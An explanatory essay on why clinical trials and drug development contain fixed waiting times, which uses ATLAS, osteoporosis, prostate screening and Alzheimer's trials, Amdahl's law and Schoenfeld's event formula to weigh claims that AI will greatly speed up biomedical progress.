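# Irreducible serial time in clinical trials, development and aging research

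## What serial time is and which delays are truly fixed

Serial time is the calendar time taken by research steps that must happen one after another. Medicine has a lot of it because many medical questions concern what happens to people years after treatment, and adding researchers does not shorten the wait for a ten-year outcome. Researchers in other fields may have to wait for a mouse to grow old, a crop to set seed or a plastic to degrade.

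Women used to take tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the action of oestrogen on breast tumours, for five years. The ATLAS trial tested whether ten would be better. *The Long and Short of Tamoxifen Therapy* reports that the trial enrolled over 12,000 women from 36 countries or regions between 1996 and 2005, nearly all of whom had already taken tamoxifen for five years. Some continued for another five years and the others stopped. *Appraising Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy in Hormone Receptor Positive HER2-Negative Breast Cancer* gives the death rate among women who continued, relative to those who stopped, as 0.97 in years 5 to 9 after diagnosis and 0.71 from year 10 onwards. *Statistical controversies in clinical research* attributes the late benefit to carryover, meaning that the first five years of treatment kept protecting both groups during the next five. The extra tablets therefore added little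 until later, and doctors needed at least 15 years of follow-up to see the effect.

The 95% confidence interval around that early estimate of 0.97 ran from 0.79 to 1.18. A trial with ten times as many patients would have narrowed the interval to roughly a third of its width, but would have provided no information about year 12.

Forecasts that AI will compress decades of biomedical progress into a few years depend on how much of the work consists of waits like this one. Faster thinking shortens nearly everything if such waits are a small part of the total, but the larger their share, the sooner further gains in speed stop making much difference. Even Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and expects a large acceleration, allows in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a project such as a cancer cure may have an irreducible minimum duration.

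### How a clinical trial produces an answer

FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide from the US drug regulator, describes the usual phases of testing a new drug in people. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people for several months to find out how much of it the body tolerates and which side effects come quickly. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. It adds safety data and helps researchers design the next trial, but it is too small to settle whether patients benefit. Phase 3 is meant to settle that, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years.

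To show benefit, a trial needs a control group of patients who get a placebo or the existing treatment. Among the ATLAS women whose tumours were sensitive to oestrogen, 12.2% of those who continued tamoxifen died of breast cancer in years 5 to 14, compared with 15% of those who stopped. Without the second figure, the first would be very little evidence of benefit. Randomisation makes the comparison fair. Chance, rather than a doctor's judgement, decides who joins which group, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

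Trials also need an endpoint, the precisely defined outcome that statisticians analyse. A clinical endpoint, such as death, a fracture or loss of function, matters directly to patients. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use instead because they can get it sooner, such as bone density in place of fractures. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) stresses that researchers expect a surrogate to predict the clinical benefit, not to measure it. Bone density is a biomarker, a measured biological indicator, but most biomarkers never become surrogates.

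Where the endpoint is an event that strikes different people at different times, the usual summary is the hazard ratio. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, define the hazard as the rate at which events occur in the next small interval of time among people who have so far escaped the event. The ratio divides one group's hazard by the other's at the same moment *t*:

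HR(*t*) = hazard in the treated group at *t* / hazard in the control group at *t*

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 0.5 means that events happen half as fast under treatment. Many analyses assume that the ratio stays constant during follow-up. In ATLAS, which gives rate ratios for whole periods that are interpreted the same way, it clearly changed. A report at year 10 would have given a mortality ratio close to 1.

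People often misread a hazard ratio as a ratio of risks. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with a yearly hazard of 5% without treatment and a hazard ratio of 0.5. After five years the risks are 22.6% and 11.9%, a ratio of 0.53, and the difference between the risk ratio and the hazard ratio grows with longer follow-up. Late hazard ratios have a subtler problem. Once a treatment has changed who survives, the survivors in the two groups differ, so the hazard ratio can change even if the drug's effect does not. This is probably a small concern for ATLAS, since deaths in the two groups were nearly equal up to year 10.

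### Latency, throughput and the critical path

Latency is the time from starting a project or experiment to having its result. Throughput is the number of results per year across all projects running in parallel. Suppose a company starts one ten-year trial every year. From the tenth year on, it gets one result a year. If it triples its budget, it can get three results a year, but the latency of each trial is still ten years.

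Claims about faster research often confuse throughput with serial time. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects published speed-ups, including an automated chemistry workflow that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Each experiment would have taken an estimated half a day by hand, so the paper counts a speed-up of about 40 times. That is correct for throughput. But if all 16 positions were busy around the clock, each experiment still occupied its position for about four and a half hours. A chemist who needed one result before designing the next experiment would have got it less than three times as fast, even if "half a day" means twelve hours.

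The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and its length sets the earliest possible finish. A trial might need eight months to manufacture the drug, four months for approvals and then 36 months of follow-up. If manufacturing and approvals run at the same time, the earliest finish is 44 months. Halving the approval time would not change that, but halving the manufacturing time would save four months. Both steps would then be on the critical path, and shortening only one of them would save no more time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) makes the same point about AI in chip design, noting that generating designs faster may not save any time if the designs were already waiting for a mandatory review.

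### Four sources of delay

Four different things can keep a result waiting, and they respond to different remedies.

| Source of delay | More people | More money | Better prediction | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the physical or biological process | No | No | Only if a forecast replaces the observation | Only by accepting such a replacement |
| Waiting for enough events | During recruitment | Yes, by enrolling more patients | Yes, by choosing patients at higher risk | Yes, by accepting an earlier endpoint |
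| Steps that need an earlier result | Little | Yes, by starting the next step early and risking waste | Yes | Sometimes, by letting steps overlap |
| Institutional time | Yes | Partly | Hardly | Yes |

The pace of the process is the hardest of these delays to shorten. Giving patients five more years of tamoxifen takes five years, and a larger budget does not make cells divide or animals age faster. It may buy a more sensitive instrument that detects a change earlier, but the biology still proceeds at the same pace.

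Waiting for events also keeps patients under observation for years, but money can shorten this wait. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, gives the example of osteoporosis, the thinning of bone that mostly affects women after menopause. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, and a trial has to run until enough have occurred to separate a drug's effect from chance. Phase 3 trials therefore typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Doubling the enrolment would roughly halve the wait for a given number of fractures if clinics could find the patients and the drug acted quickly, but sponsors are rarely eager to pay for it.

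Teslo's larger point is a reply to Amodei, who speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. She argues that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis supports her argument. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of 57.8% across diseases, yet the trials are still enormous. She concedes in a footnote that sponsors can stop a trial early when the effect is overwhelming. Follow-up may therefore be shorter for a drug that works much better, but not for one that is only more certain to work.

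Greater confidence in a drug should reduce the delays that arise because each trial phase depends on the one before. Sponsors cannot choose sensible phase 2 doses until phase 1 has shown what people tolerate, and phase 3 depends on phase 2 in the same way. A sponsor could save up to two years by starting phase 3 without waiting for phase 2 results. By the FDA's figures, however, only about 33% of drugs move on from phase 2, so roughly two times in three the sponsor would be paying for a large trial, and patients would be taking the drug, when phase 2 results would have stopped its development. If better prediction raised that 33% to 90%, starting early would be much less risky. Sponsors would also have to start over with a new drug less often, because fewer drugs would fail.

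Institutional time covers contracts, ethics reviews, permits and the waits for each. It is the least fixed of the four. The UK government's *Government drives forward its 150-day clinical trial target* (2026) reports that the average set-up time for commercial trials fell from 169 days to 122 in a year. The UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* defines set-up as the time from the application for regulatory approval to the first participant. The UK government also reports that the approval step alone fell from 91 days to 41 after reforms and new digital platforms at the medicines regulator. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been notified. Teslo estimates, based only on informal interviews, that trials start there about twice as fast as in the US.

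These are real savings and they apply to every trial. Set beside a three-year wait for fractures, though, 47 days comes to about 4%.

### Fixed for which question, by which method?

Whether a delay is irreducible depends on the question and the method used to answer it. If the question is whether a drug prevents fractures over three years, and the method is to count fractures, the trial must take at least three years. Researchers can measure sooner whether the drug thickens bone. If thicker bone reliably means fewer fractures, that measurement can answer the original question, and the three-year delay was never irreducible. Amodei similarly argues that constraints that are hard in the short run may soften later, for instance if researchers learn to use cell cultures to answer questions that now require live animals.

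Using an earlier measurement in place of a slow outcome may not save much time. Cancer recurrence is a natural candidate in ATLAS because it comes before death from the cancer, but the recurrence ratio in years 5 to 9 was 0.90, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.02, so a cautious reader could not rule out no effect. The ratio fell to 0.75 only from year 10. A substitute also needs proof. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group reserves the term "validated surrogate endpoint" for measurements with strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit to patients. Such evidence exists only where somebody has already waited for the slow outcome, so only later drugs benefit from the time saved.

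### Amdahl's law

How much can a project gain if part of it will not speed up? The standard answer comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors helps only with the part of a program that they can share. Let *s* be the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, and let *k* be the factor by which everything else speeds up. If the project took one unit of time before, it now takes *s* for the fixed part plus (1 − *s*)/*k* for the rest. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

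S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As *k* grows, the second term vanishes and *S* approaches 1/*s*.

A hypothetical ten-year project with five years of unavoidable follow-up and five years of design, paperwork and analysis has *s* = 0.5. If the design, paperwork and analysis go ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 years and *S* is 1.82. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider that future AI could speed up physical research tasks by as much as 25 times and cognitive ones by as much as 100. If everything except the follow-up went 25 times faster, the project would take 5.2 years. At 100 times faster it would take 5.05, about eight weeks less. With infinite *k* it would take five years, half the original time. A surrogate endpoint that cut the follow-up from five years to four would save a year, twice as much as going from tenfold to infinite speed.

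The formula's assumptions only partly hold in real research. It treats the work as one chain, so it misses the overlaps that a critical path captures. It also assumes a fixed task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law from computing, under which extra capacity can be used to solve more problems in the same time instead of the same problem in less time. Amdahl's ceiling applies to latency, but throughput can keep growing past it.

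The assumption most open to dispute is that *s* is constant. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists the fixed split between serial and parallel work among the premises that modern computers no longer satisfy. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, raises the same doubt about science, where better intelligence might change the proportions past some threshold. He still finds the law a reasonable starting point. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 90% of what holds back pure mathematics and 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, which would limit the speedup to 10 times and about 1.4 times, respectively. Those shares are illustrative rather than measured, and the limit is very sensitive to them. If the fixed share in mathematics were 20% instead of 10%, the limit would drop from 10 times to 5.

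## Where the years go between discovery and approval

To apply Amdahl's law usefully to drug development, we need to know how long each stage takes and how much of it could shrink. The best records cover the years of human testing. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, had start dates for 405 of the 440 innovative drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median time from the first test in humans to approval was 8.3 years, and it changed little during the decade. Some drugs took more than 20 years.

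Newer drugs have not clearly reached approval faster. In *Accelerating Drug Development*, a white paper from the trial-services company IQVIA, Smith, Hart and colleagues report a median of about 8 years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 products. They measured to the first approval anywhere in the world, whereas Brown and colleagues measured to US approval, so a small difference between the medians means little. Infectious disease drugs took 7.6 years, cancer drugs 8.1 and drugs for immune diseases 9.2. Times varied much more within a field than between fields. A quarter of cancer drugs took 5.7 years or less, and another quarter took at least 11.8.

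Both analyses cover only drugs that reached the market, so their medians exclude the years companies spend on drugs that fail.

### How a few drugs took three years

The fastest approval that Brown and colleagues found was for osimertinib, a lung cancer drug. It entered human testing in March 2013, and the FDA approved it 984 days later, about a third of the median time. This was an accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on a surrogate endpoint while the company collects further evidence. Full approval came in March 2017, four years after human testing began, so some of the waiting took place after the drug went on sale.

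Sotorasib, another lung cancer drug, took about 2.8 years from first dose to approval. Smith and colleagues describe how Amgen ran phases 1 and 2 as one continuous trial. When the first patients responded, Amgen enlarged the trial instead of setting up a new one, and it had the decisive results in about 1.2 years. It applied for approval roughly two and a half years after the first dose, and the FDA's review took about five months. Amgen avoided a gap between phases, but it also used tumour shrinkage as its endpoint and still had to run a confirmatory trial for the FDA.

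Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, was in development for 1,043 days without accelerated approval. It was part of Vertex's fourth marketed cystic fibrosis product, and each of the first three took more than 2,000 days to develop. Brown and colleagues credit the company's experience and its clearer idea of what regulators wanted. This suggests that development time may be reduced without changing the biology, but the example covers only one company and one disease, and elexacaftor's larger effect may also have made it easier to test.

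Brown and colleagues estimated how much each FDA programme changed development time when the others stayed the same. Accelerated approval was associated with 3.0 years shorter development (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to drugs with promising early results, was associated with 1.3 years shorter development, but the lower end of the interval was zero. Drugs for rare diseases took 1.5 years longer, even though their trials are smaller. These patients are hard to find, and researchers may first have to work out a suitable endpoint.

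These associations may not be causal, because drugs that qualify for accelerated approval tend to treat serious diseases and show striking early results, so they might have moved quickly anyway. Even so, the largest saving is associated with accelerated approval, which lets companies use an earlier measurement.

### A budget for the whole path

Records of the stages before human testing are much poorer. The industry group PhRMA estimates that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, according to CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery*, a Reuters report from November 2026. Subtracting 8.3 years for the later stages leaves roughly two to seven years for discovery and preclinical work. In discovery, researchers choose a biological target and design a molecule that acts on it. In preclinical work, they test the molecule in cells and animals and develop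 a way to manufacture it. The company then files an investigational new drug application, or IND, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the first human trial.

The phase lengths in the table below come from the FDA's public guide, except for the two-year upper limit on phase 1, which is from FDA (2026) and applies to first-in-human trials in the US. If each phase takes the midpoint of its range, counting "several months" as six, phases 1 and 2 take 15 months each and phase 3 takes 30. With a ten-month review, the total is 70 months, against a median of about 100. The other 30 months would cover trials that companies had to repeat and gaps between phases.

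| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | About 2 to 7 years | PhRMA's total minus 8.3 years |
| Phase 1 | Several months to 2 years | FDA descriptions |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | FDA description |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | FDA description |
| Gaps and repeated trials | About 2.5 years | Remainder, using midpoints |
| FDA review | 10 months, or 6 with priority | FDA goals |
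| First human test to approval | 8.3 years | Median measured by Brown and colleagues |

The figure for gaps is the least reliable in the table. The time left over after subtracting the phases could be anywhere from zero, if every phase took as long as its range allows, to five and a half years, if every phase were as short as possible.

Regulatory review usually takes up a small share of development time, unless a drug fails to win approval in the first round, which was associated with 829 extra days of review. Two drugs got through review in about 75 days. Drugs with priority review spent 103 fewer days under review, but Brown and colleagues detected no effect on total development time. Even so, companies have paid $100 million or more for vouchers that cut the FDA's review target from ten months to six, or nearly $1 million for each day cut.

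### Inside one phase 3 trial

Work on a phase 3 trial begins with site start-up, when the company running it chooses hospitals, signs a contract with each, obtains ethics approval and trains the staff. The hospitals then enrol patients, which took nine years in the ATLAS tamoxifen trial. Each patient takes the treatment and returns for check-ups over a planned period, and the trial usually can't finish until the last person to join has completed that period. Many trials instead finish when enough outcomes have occurred.

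After the final visits, staff track down missing entries and correct errors. They then lock the database so nobody can change the data after seeing the results. Statisticians compare the groups, and the company writes its report.

The table below shows two invented trials. One counts fractures over three years, the low end of Teslo's range for osteoporosis trials. The other measures tumour shrinkage after six months. Start-up takes four months in both, close to the recent UK average of 122 days. The remaining durations are assumptions.

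| Part of the trial | Fracture trial | Tumour trial | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site start-up | 4 months | 4 months | Institutional time |
| Enrolment | 12 months | 12 months | Finding patients, plus institutional time |
| Treatment and follow-up of the last patient | 36 months | 6 months | Pace of the disease and waiting for events |
| Database lock | 2 months | 2 months | Institutional time |
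| Analysis and report | 2 months | 2 months | Needs the locked data, plus institutional time |
| Total | 56 months | 26 months | |

If start-up, database lock and analysis took no time at all, the fracture trial would still last 48 months, a reduction of 14%. Enrolment is harder to classify, because part of the year is spent finding eligible, willing people and part is lost because hospitals open late. If half of that year is administrative, removing that half as well would shorten the fracture trial to 42 months, a reduction of 25%. The same cuts would shorten the tumour trial from 26 months to 12, a reduction of 54%.

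The administrative work is the same in both trials, but it takes up a much larger share of the tumour trial's length because patients do not have to be followed for long. Any single percentage for administrative time will therefore be wrong for many drugs.

### Is 45% of the time administrative?

In April 2026, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a plan to monitor trials in real time and said that paperwork and administrative tasks take up roughly 45% of the time between phase 1 and the application for approval. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports the claim without giving a source or method, and the FDA's press release does not include the figure.

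The budget above allows a rough check of the 45% figure. Subtracting a ten-month review from the 8.3-year median leaves 7.5 years, and 45% of that is 3.4 years. At the midpoints, trials take up about five of the 7.5 years and gaps take up 2.5. If a quarter of the trial time were administrative, as in the fracture example, and all of the gap time were too, the administrative total would be 3.75 years, or 50%. If only half of the gap time were administrative, the share would drop to a third.

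So 45% is possible, but only if most of the time between trials counts as paperwork, which seems generous. Companies also use these gaps to interpret results, choose doses, raise money and manufacture more of the drug. Some of the gap may be a second phase 2 trial, run because the first gave an unclear answer. For a single trial with long follow-up, 45% looks too high. The fracture trial would reach only 36% even if all of its enrolment counted as administrative.

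Staff do much of their paperwork while patients are taking the drug, so that work doesn't delay approval. If Makary's 45% figure describes how people spend their working hours, eliminating that work could shorten development by far less than 45%. Even if the figure is right and all of that time disappeared, the median drug would still need nearly five years from first human test to approval.

### The FDA's real-time trials

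Hospitals normally send trial data to the company, which analyses them and later submits them to the FDA. Under its real-time scheme, the agency receives selected results while the trial is still running, so regulators can see that a patient has developed a fever or a tumour has shrunk before the report is finished. Companies share data items agreed in advance rather than their whole database (Potter, 2026, *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*).

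The first two tests were AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's early trial in small cell lung cancer. FDA announced on 28 April that it had received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial. Amgen was then still choosing its final sites. FDA also asked for comments on a larger pilot and planned to select participants in August.

Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, estimated that the approach could cut total trial duration by 20 to 40%. Earlier access to data could not save that much within either of the invented trials, because even instantaneous database lock and analysis would shorten the fracture trial by only 7% and the tumour trial by 15%. Most of the saving would have to come from the gaps between phases, which the FDA hopes to eliminate or minimise. Removing two and a half years of gaps from a total of seven and a half years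 would save a third, which is within Walsh's range. But this would work only if waiting for the FDA to see the data caused the gaps, and companies would still have to design the next trial and open its sites.

The validated signals show that the data connection works, but not whether it will help AstraZeneca finish sooner. Nobody has yet published a comparison of either trial's duration with and without it. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA, told Potter that she doubted the approach had broad practical value outside a relatively small number of high-risk studies. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked for clearer objectives and specific metrics. By November, Schell still considered it an open question whether real-time reporting would meaningfully shorten development (*Washington's Clinical Trial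 Alphabet Soup*).

### New programmes in autumn 2026

The measures announced that autumn mostly deal with work that comes before or between trials. On 15 September the FDA opened applications for its Expedited IND Pilot, which pairs companies with research institutions that help them prepare for a first human trial. The FDA will review parts of each application as they become ready, before the formal submission. The pilot also encourages companies to arrange ethics review and open trial sites at the same time. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* says the agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs by 18 December.

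Since the formal IND review takes only 30 days, the pilot can save much more time by helping companies submit sooner or avoid a safety hold than by speeding up the FDA's review. Mondaq claims that China and Australia get from early discovery to an IND 50 to 70% faster than the rest of the world. If that is true, the US has plenty of room to improve. However, the pilot would not shorten how long animals must receive a drug in a toxicity study.

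On 30 September ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious health research, launched a larger programme called SURPASS. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) describes plans for permanent trials that can test one drug after another with shared control groups and continuous analysis, and for software to automate much of the start-up work. A companion project, STACK, would use AI to open trial sites faster. It is also meant to help hospitals with no research experience begin running trials, according to ExecutiveGov's *HHS Unveils SURPASS Program to Modernize Clinical Trials*.

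STACK is relevant to enrolment, one of the longer parts of a trial, because more sites could shorten it. But proposal summaries for SURPASS were not due until 30 November, so any time savings are still only hoped for.

### What AI has saved so far

The largest savings that drugmakers report are in discovery. Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, told Reuters that the average time from starting a project to having a drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. According to Novo Nordisk figures carried by CNA, AI has cut the number of rounds of designing, making and testing molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds follow one another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12, saving a year. Going from eight rounds to three accounts for 40 of the 52 weeks saved, so better guesses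 about which molecules to make mattered more than faster laboratory work.

Sanofi says an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for lunsekimig, an asthma treatment, and saved at least a year. In this case, prediction replaced a step on the critical path. Whether skipping the study was the right decision will depend on whether later trials support the dose. Sanofi's head of computational research forecasts that AI will shorten early discovery by 20 to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five.

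The companies reported all these figures, and none comes from a comparison of similar projects with and without AI. They are still plausible, since discovery involves many design choices and few unavoidable waits of several years. It is less clear whether approvals will come sooner. In March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drug candidates in clinical testing, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped compile the count, told Reuters that he did not expect these drugs to win approval faster, because human trials and regulators remain bottlenecks.

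The most prominent 2026 figure in trial operations is an estimate that an AI agent for clinical monitoring could speed up the development of a cancer drug by about 18 weeks. Clinical monitoring means checking that hospitals follow the trial plan and record data properly. Medable (2026), which sells trial software and owns the agent, announced the estimate in August and attributed it to an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development.

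Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* puts the saving from the same analysis at about 10 weeks, but the original announcement supports the higher number. It attributes 109 to 119 days (16 to 17 weeks) to faster enrolment and about two weeks to earlier database lock, for a total of 18 or 19 weeks. Axios gives no breakdown, and no component in the announcement equals 10 weeks. Clinical Trials Arena repeats the 18 weeks but attributes them all to enrolment, leaving none for the earlier lock.

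Neither number was measured in a trial that compared the agent with ordinary monitoring. Medable supplied the time savings from its own operations, and Tufts put them into a financial model of a cancer drug programme. The model can show what saving 18 weeks would be worth to a drugmaker, but not whether the agent saves that much time. The announcement also does not explain how a tool for checking sites would bring in patients almost four months sooner, so the enrolment figure is hard to accept until the promised peer-reviewed paper appears. Axios points out that people would presumably have to check the agent's work, which could use up some of the time saved. Even if the agent does save 18 weeks, that is about 4% of the median time for a cancer drug.

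The FDA also uses AI in its own work. The Decoder reports that early pilot projects cut administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. But FDA employees have said that the agency's internal AI tool, Elsa, invents studies, so reviewers need time to check its output. Speeding up individual tasks also does not necessarily shorten the review, and the whole review accounts for only about a tenth of the 8.3 years.

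Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, thinks that AI could cut drug development from 12 years to 8, but that getting there would probably take a decade. He expects slower progress than much of the technology industry does, even though he sits on Anthropic's board. *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, summarises his comments to the Financial Times. If his 12 years include discovery, the 12 to 18 months that Novartis says it has already saved there would count towards the four-year reduction. The other two and a half to three years would have to come from preclinical work, clinical trials and review.

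## Waiting for enough outcomes to occur

Follow-up took 36 of the 56 months in the invented fracture trial. Many real trials of this kind are event-driven, meaning they end once the number of outcomes reaches a target the company set in advance. The wait depends on the size of that target and how quickly patients have the outcomes.

### Why events matter more than patients

Suppose a trial enrols 100,000 people to test a drug against fractures, and only 50 of them break a bone. Almost everyone in both groups has the same result, so the evidence comes from how the 50 fractures divide between the groups. If the groups are equal in size and the drug does nothing, each fracture is equally likely to come from either group. If the drug has a hazard ratio of 0.8, about 44% of the fractures should come from the treated group (0.8 out of 1.8). Reliably distinguishing a 44% share from an even split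 takes several hundred fractures, so 50 are too few.

The statistician David Schoenfeld published a formula for the number of events in 1983. For two groups of equal size it is

D = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

- D is the number of events needed in both groups together.
- HR is the hazard ratio that the trial should be able to detect, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- z₁ depends on the significance level. It is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5%, at which a useless drug would appear to help or harm in one trial out of 20.
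- z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it is real. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

Schoenfeld's formula comes from comparing the effect, ln HR, with its standard error, which is about 2/√D for equal groups and so shrinks as events accumulate. Planners want the true effect to be z₁ + z₂, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. Setting the size of ln HR equal to 2.8 × 2/√D and solving for D gives the formula. A hazard ratio of 0.8 (ln HR = −0.223) needs about 630 events, while a hazard ratio of 0.5 (ln HR = −0.693) needs about 65.

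The formula does not include the number of patients. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains that recruitment and follow-up affect how long the events take to occur, but not how many the trial needs. That number does depend on how patients are split between groups, and it rises from 630 to about 709 if two patients receive the drug for every one in the control group.

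### Turning events into years

Suppose that events occur at a rate of 5% a year in the control group and the hazard ratio is 0.8, so the rate under treatment is 4%. The average is 4.5%, so 630 events require about 14,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). The company could follow 14,000 people for one year or 3,500 for four. On these assumptions, it can save three years by enrolling another 10,500 people.

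The calculation assumes that everyone joins on the same day, nobody drops out, the event rates stay constant and the treatment works fully from the start. It also ignores that people stop contributing after their first event. If we allow for this, 3,500 people would have only about 576 events in four years, and the company would need about 3,830 people. That correction is small, but the assumption of an immediate effect can be badly wrong.

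### Effect lag

Effect lag is the delay between starting a treatment and the first difference in outcomes. If the lag is one year, a company that follows 14,000 people for one year will get all the events it planned for and see no benefit. If it continues, the events from the first year will still add noise to the comparison. Let T₀ be the time the trial would need without a lag, L the lag and T the time it needs with one. For the standard analysis, the relationship is approximately

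(T − L)² / T = T₀

With 3,500 people and a one-year lag, the wait grows from 4 years to 5.8. With 14,000 people, it grows from 1 year to 2.6. A trial of 140,000 people would need about five weeks without the lag and 1.4 years with it. Statisticians who knew the lag in advance could save some time by giving early events less weight, but they could not get an answer before the lag ended.

Prostate cancer screening takes many years to show an effect on deaths because the tumours it finds might take many years to kill. The European trial of the PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood, began in 1993 and includes more than 160,000 men, according to University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study*. The first findings came in 2009, after nine years of follow-up. Universimed's *Long-Term Outcomes from a Landmark Prostate Cancer Screening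 Trial* reports that they showed 7 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men screened, and that death rates in the screening and control groups had begun to diverge only after seven or eight years. By 23 years there were 22 fewer prostate cancer deaths per 10,000 men, or one death prevented for every 456 men invited, according to *Twenty-Three-Year Follow-Up on European Randomized Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (2026).

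Nine years of follow-up in 160,000 men comes to more than 1.4 million person-years. A one-year trial of 1.4 million men would have had about the same number of person-years but would almost certainly have found no difference in deaths.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, work faster. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* describes an analysis by Yourman and colleagues of eight trials with 65,383 adults who had no known heart or artery disease. Treating 100 people for 2.5 years prevented one major cardiovascular event. This figure depends both on how quickly the drug acts and on how often untreated people have heart attacks and strokes. A group at higher risk would reach the same benefit sooner even if the drug acted no faster.

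The WOSCOPS trial gave pravastatin or a placebo to 6,595 men with high cholesterol and followed them for an average of 4.9 years. *Undertreatment or Overtreatment With Statins* reports that pravastatin reduced heart attacks and coronary deaths by 31%, but that there was no significant reduction in deaths from all causes until the ten-year follow-up. The time the drug takes to work may explain only part of this delay. Few middle-aged men die within five years, and many of those deaths have causes a statin cannot prevent.

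### Finding the patients

The choice between 14,000 people for one year and 3,500 for four also assumes the patients are available immediately. Suppose hospitals can recruit 1,000 people a year. If the company stops recruiting at 3,500, the trial will reach 14,000 person-years after about 5.8 years. If it keeps recruiting until the end, the trial will reach that total after 5.3 years with about 5,300 people. The extra 1,800 patients save less than six months because the last to join are followed only briefly. Raising the recruitment target to 14,000 would save no more time, since the trial would end before most of those patients could join.

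Opening a trial at more hospitals helps if there are more patients to find. For a rare disease, there may not be 3,500 eligible people in the world, and other companies may be trying to recruit the same people.

### Waiting for a slow disease

Some trials measure a score instead of counting events, but they still have to wait for the disease to progress. The A4 study tested solanezumab, an antibody against amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Its participants had raised amyloid but no symptoms, and the main outcome was a score on tests of memory and thinking. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* cites estimates that this stage may begin as long as 30 years before dementia. However many people joined, the researchers had to wait for the average score to fall in the placebo group.

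Finding suitable people was slow too. According to *Scalable markers for early cognitive decline*, 4,486 of the 6,763 people initially screened had a brain scan for amyloid, and 1,169 joined the trial. Each participant was due to receive infusions for 240 weeks, about four and a half years. Alzforum's *Legacy of A4 Secondary Prevention Study Goes Beyond Negative Result* explains that solanezumab had only a tiny effect in people who already had symptoms, so the A4 researchers quadrupled the dose and added more than a year of treatment. The trial launched in 2013, and Eli Lilly announced the result in March 2023.

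Solanezumab did not work. The average score fell by 1.43 points in the solanezumab group and 1.13 in the placebo group (Medical Xpress, 2023), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was long enough for the disease to progress, since about a third of participants developed symptoms. But solanezumab binds single amyloid molecules and does not clear the plaques they form, so we can learn little from the result about antibodies that do clear plaques, which need separate trials.

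The next such trial, AHEAD 3-45, uses a blood test to decide who should have a scan. Alzforum reports that this reduces the time and cost of recruitment. Participants still have to take either lecanemab, an antibody that does clear plaques, or a placebo for about four years.

### Fractures and the limits of a good animal model

The good rat model that Teslo describes has not made osteoporosis trials shorter, because the number of outcomes a trial needs under Schoenfeld's formula does not depend on how confident the company was beforehand that the drug would work.

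Merck designed its trial of odanacatib, a drug that slows the breakdown of bone, to have 90% power to detect a 35% reduction in hip fractures. With z₂ at 1.28, the formula gives 226 events, close to the 237 Merck planned for. Only about 0.5% of women on placebo had a hip fracture each year, so even with more than 16,000 women in the trial, Merck expected to wait up to five years for enough fractures.

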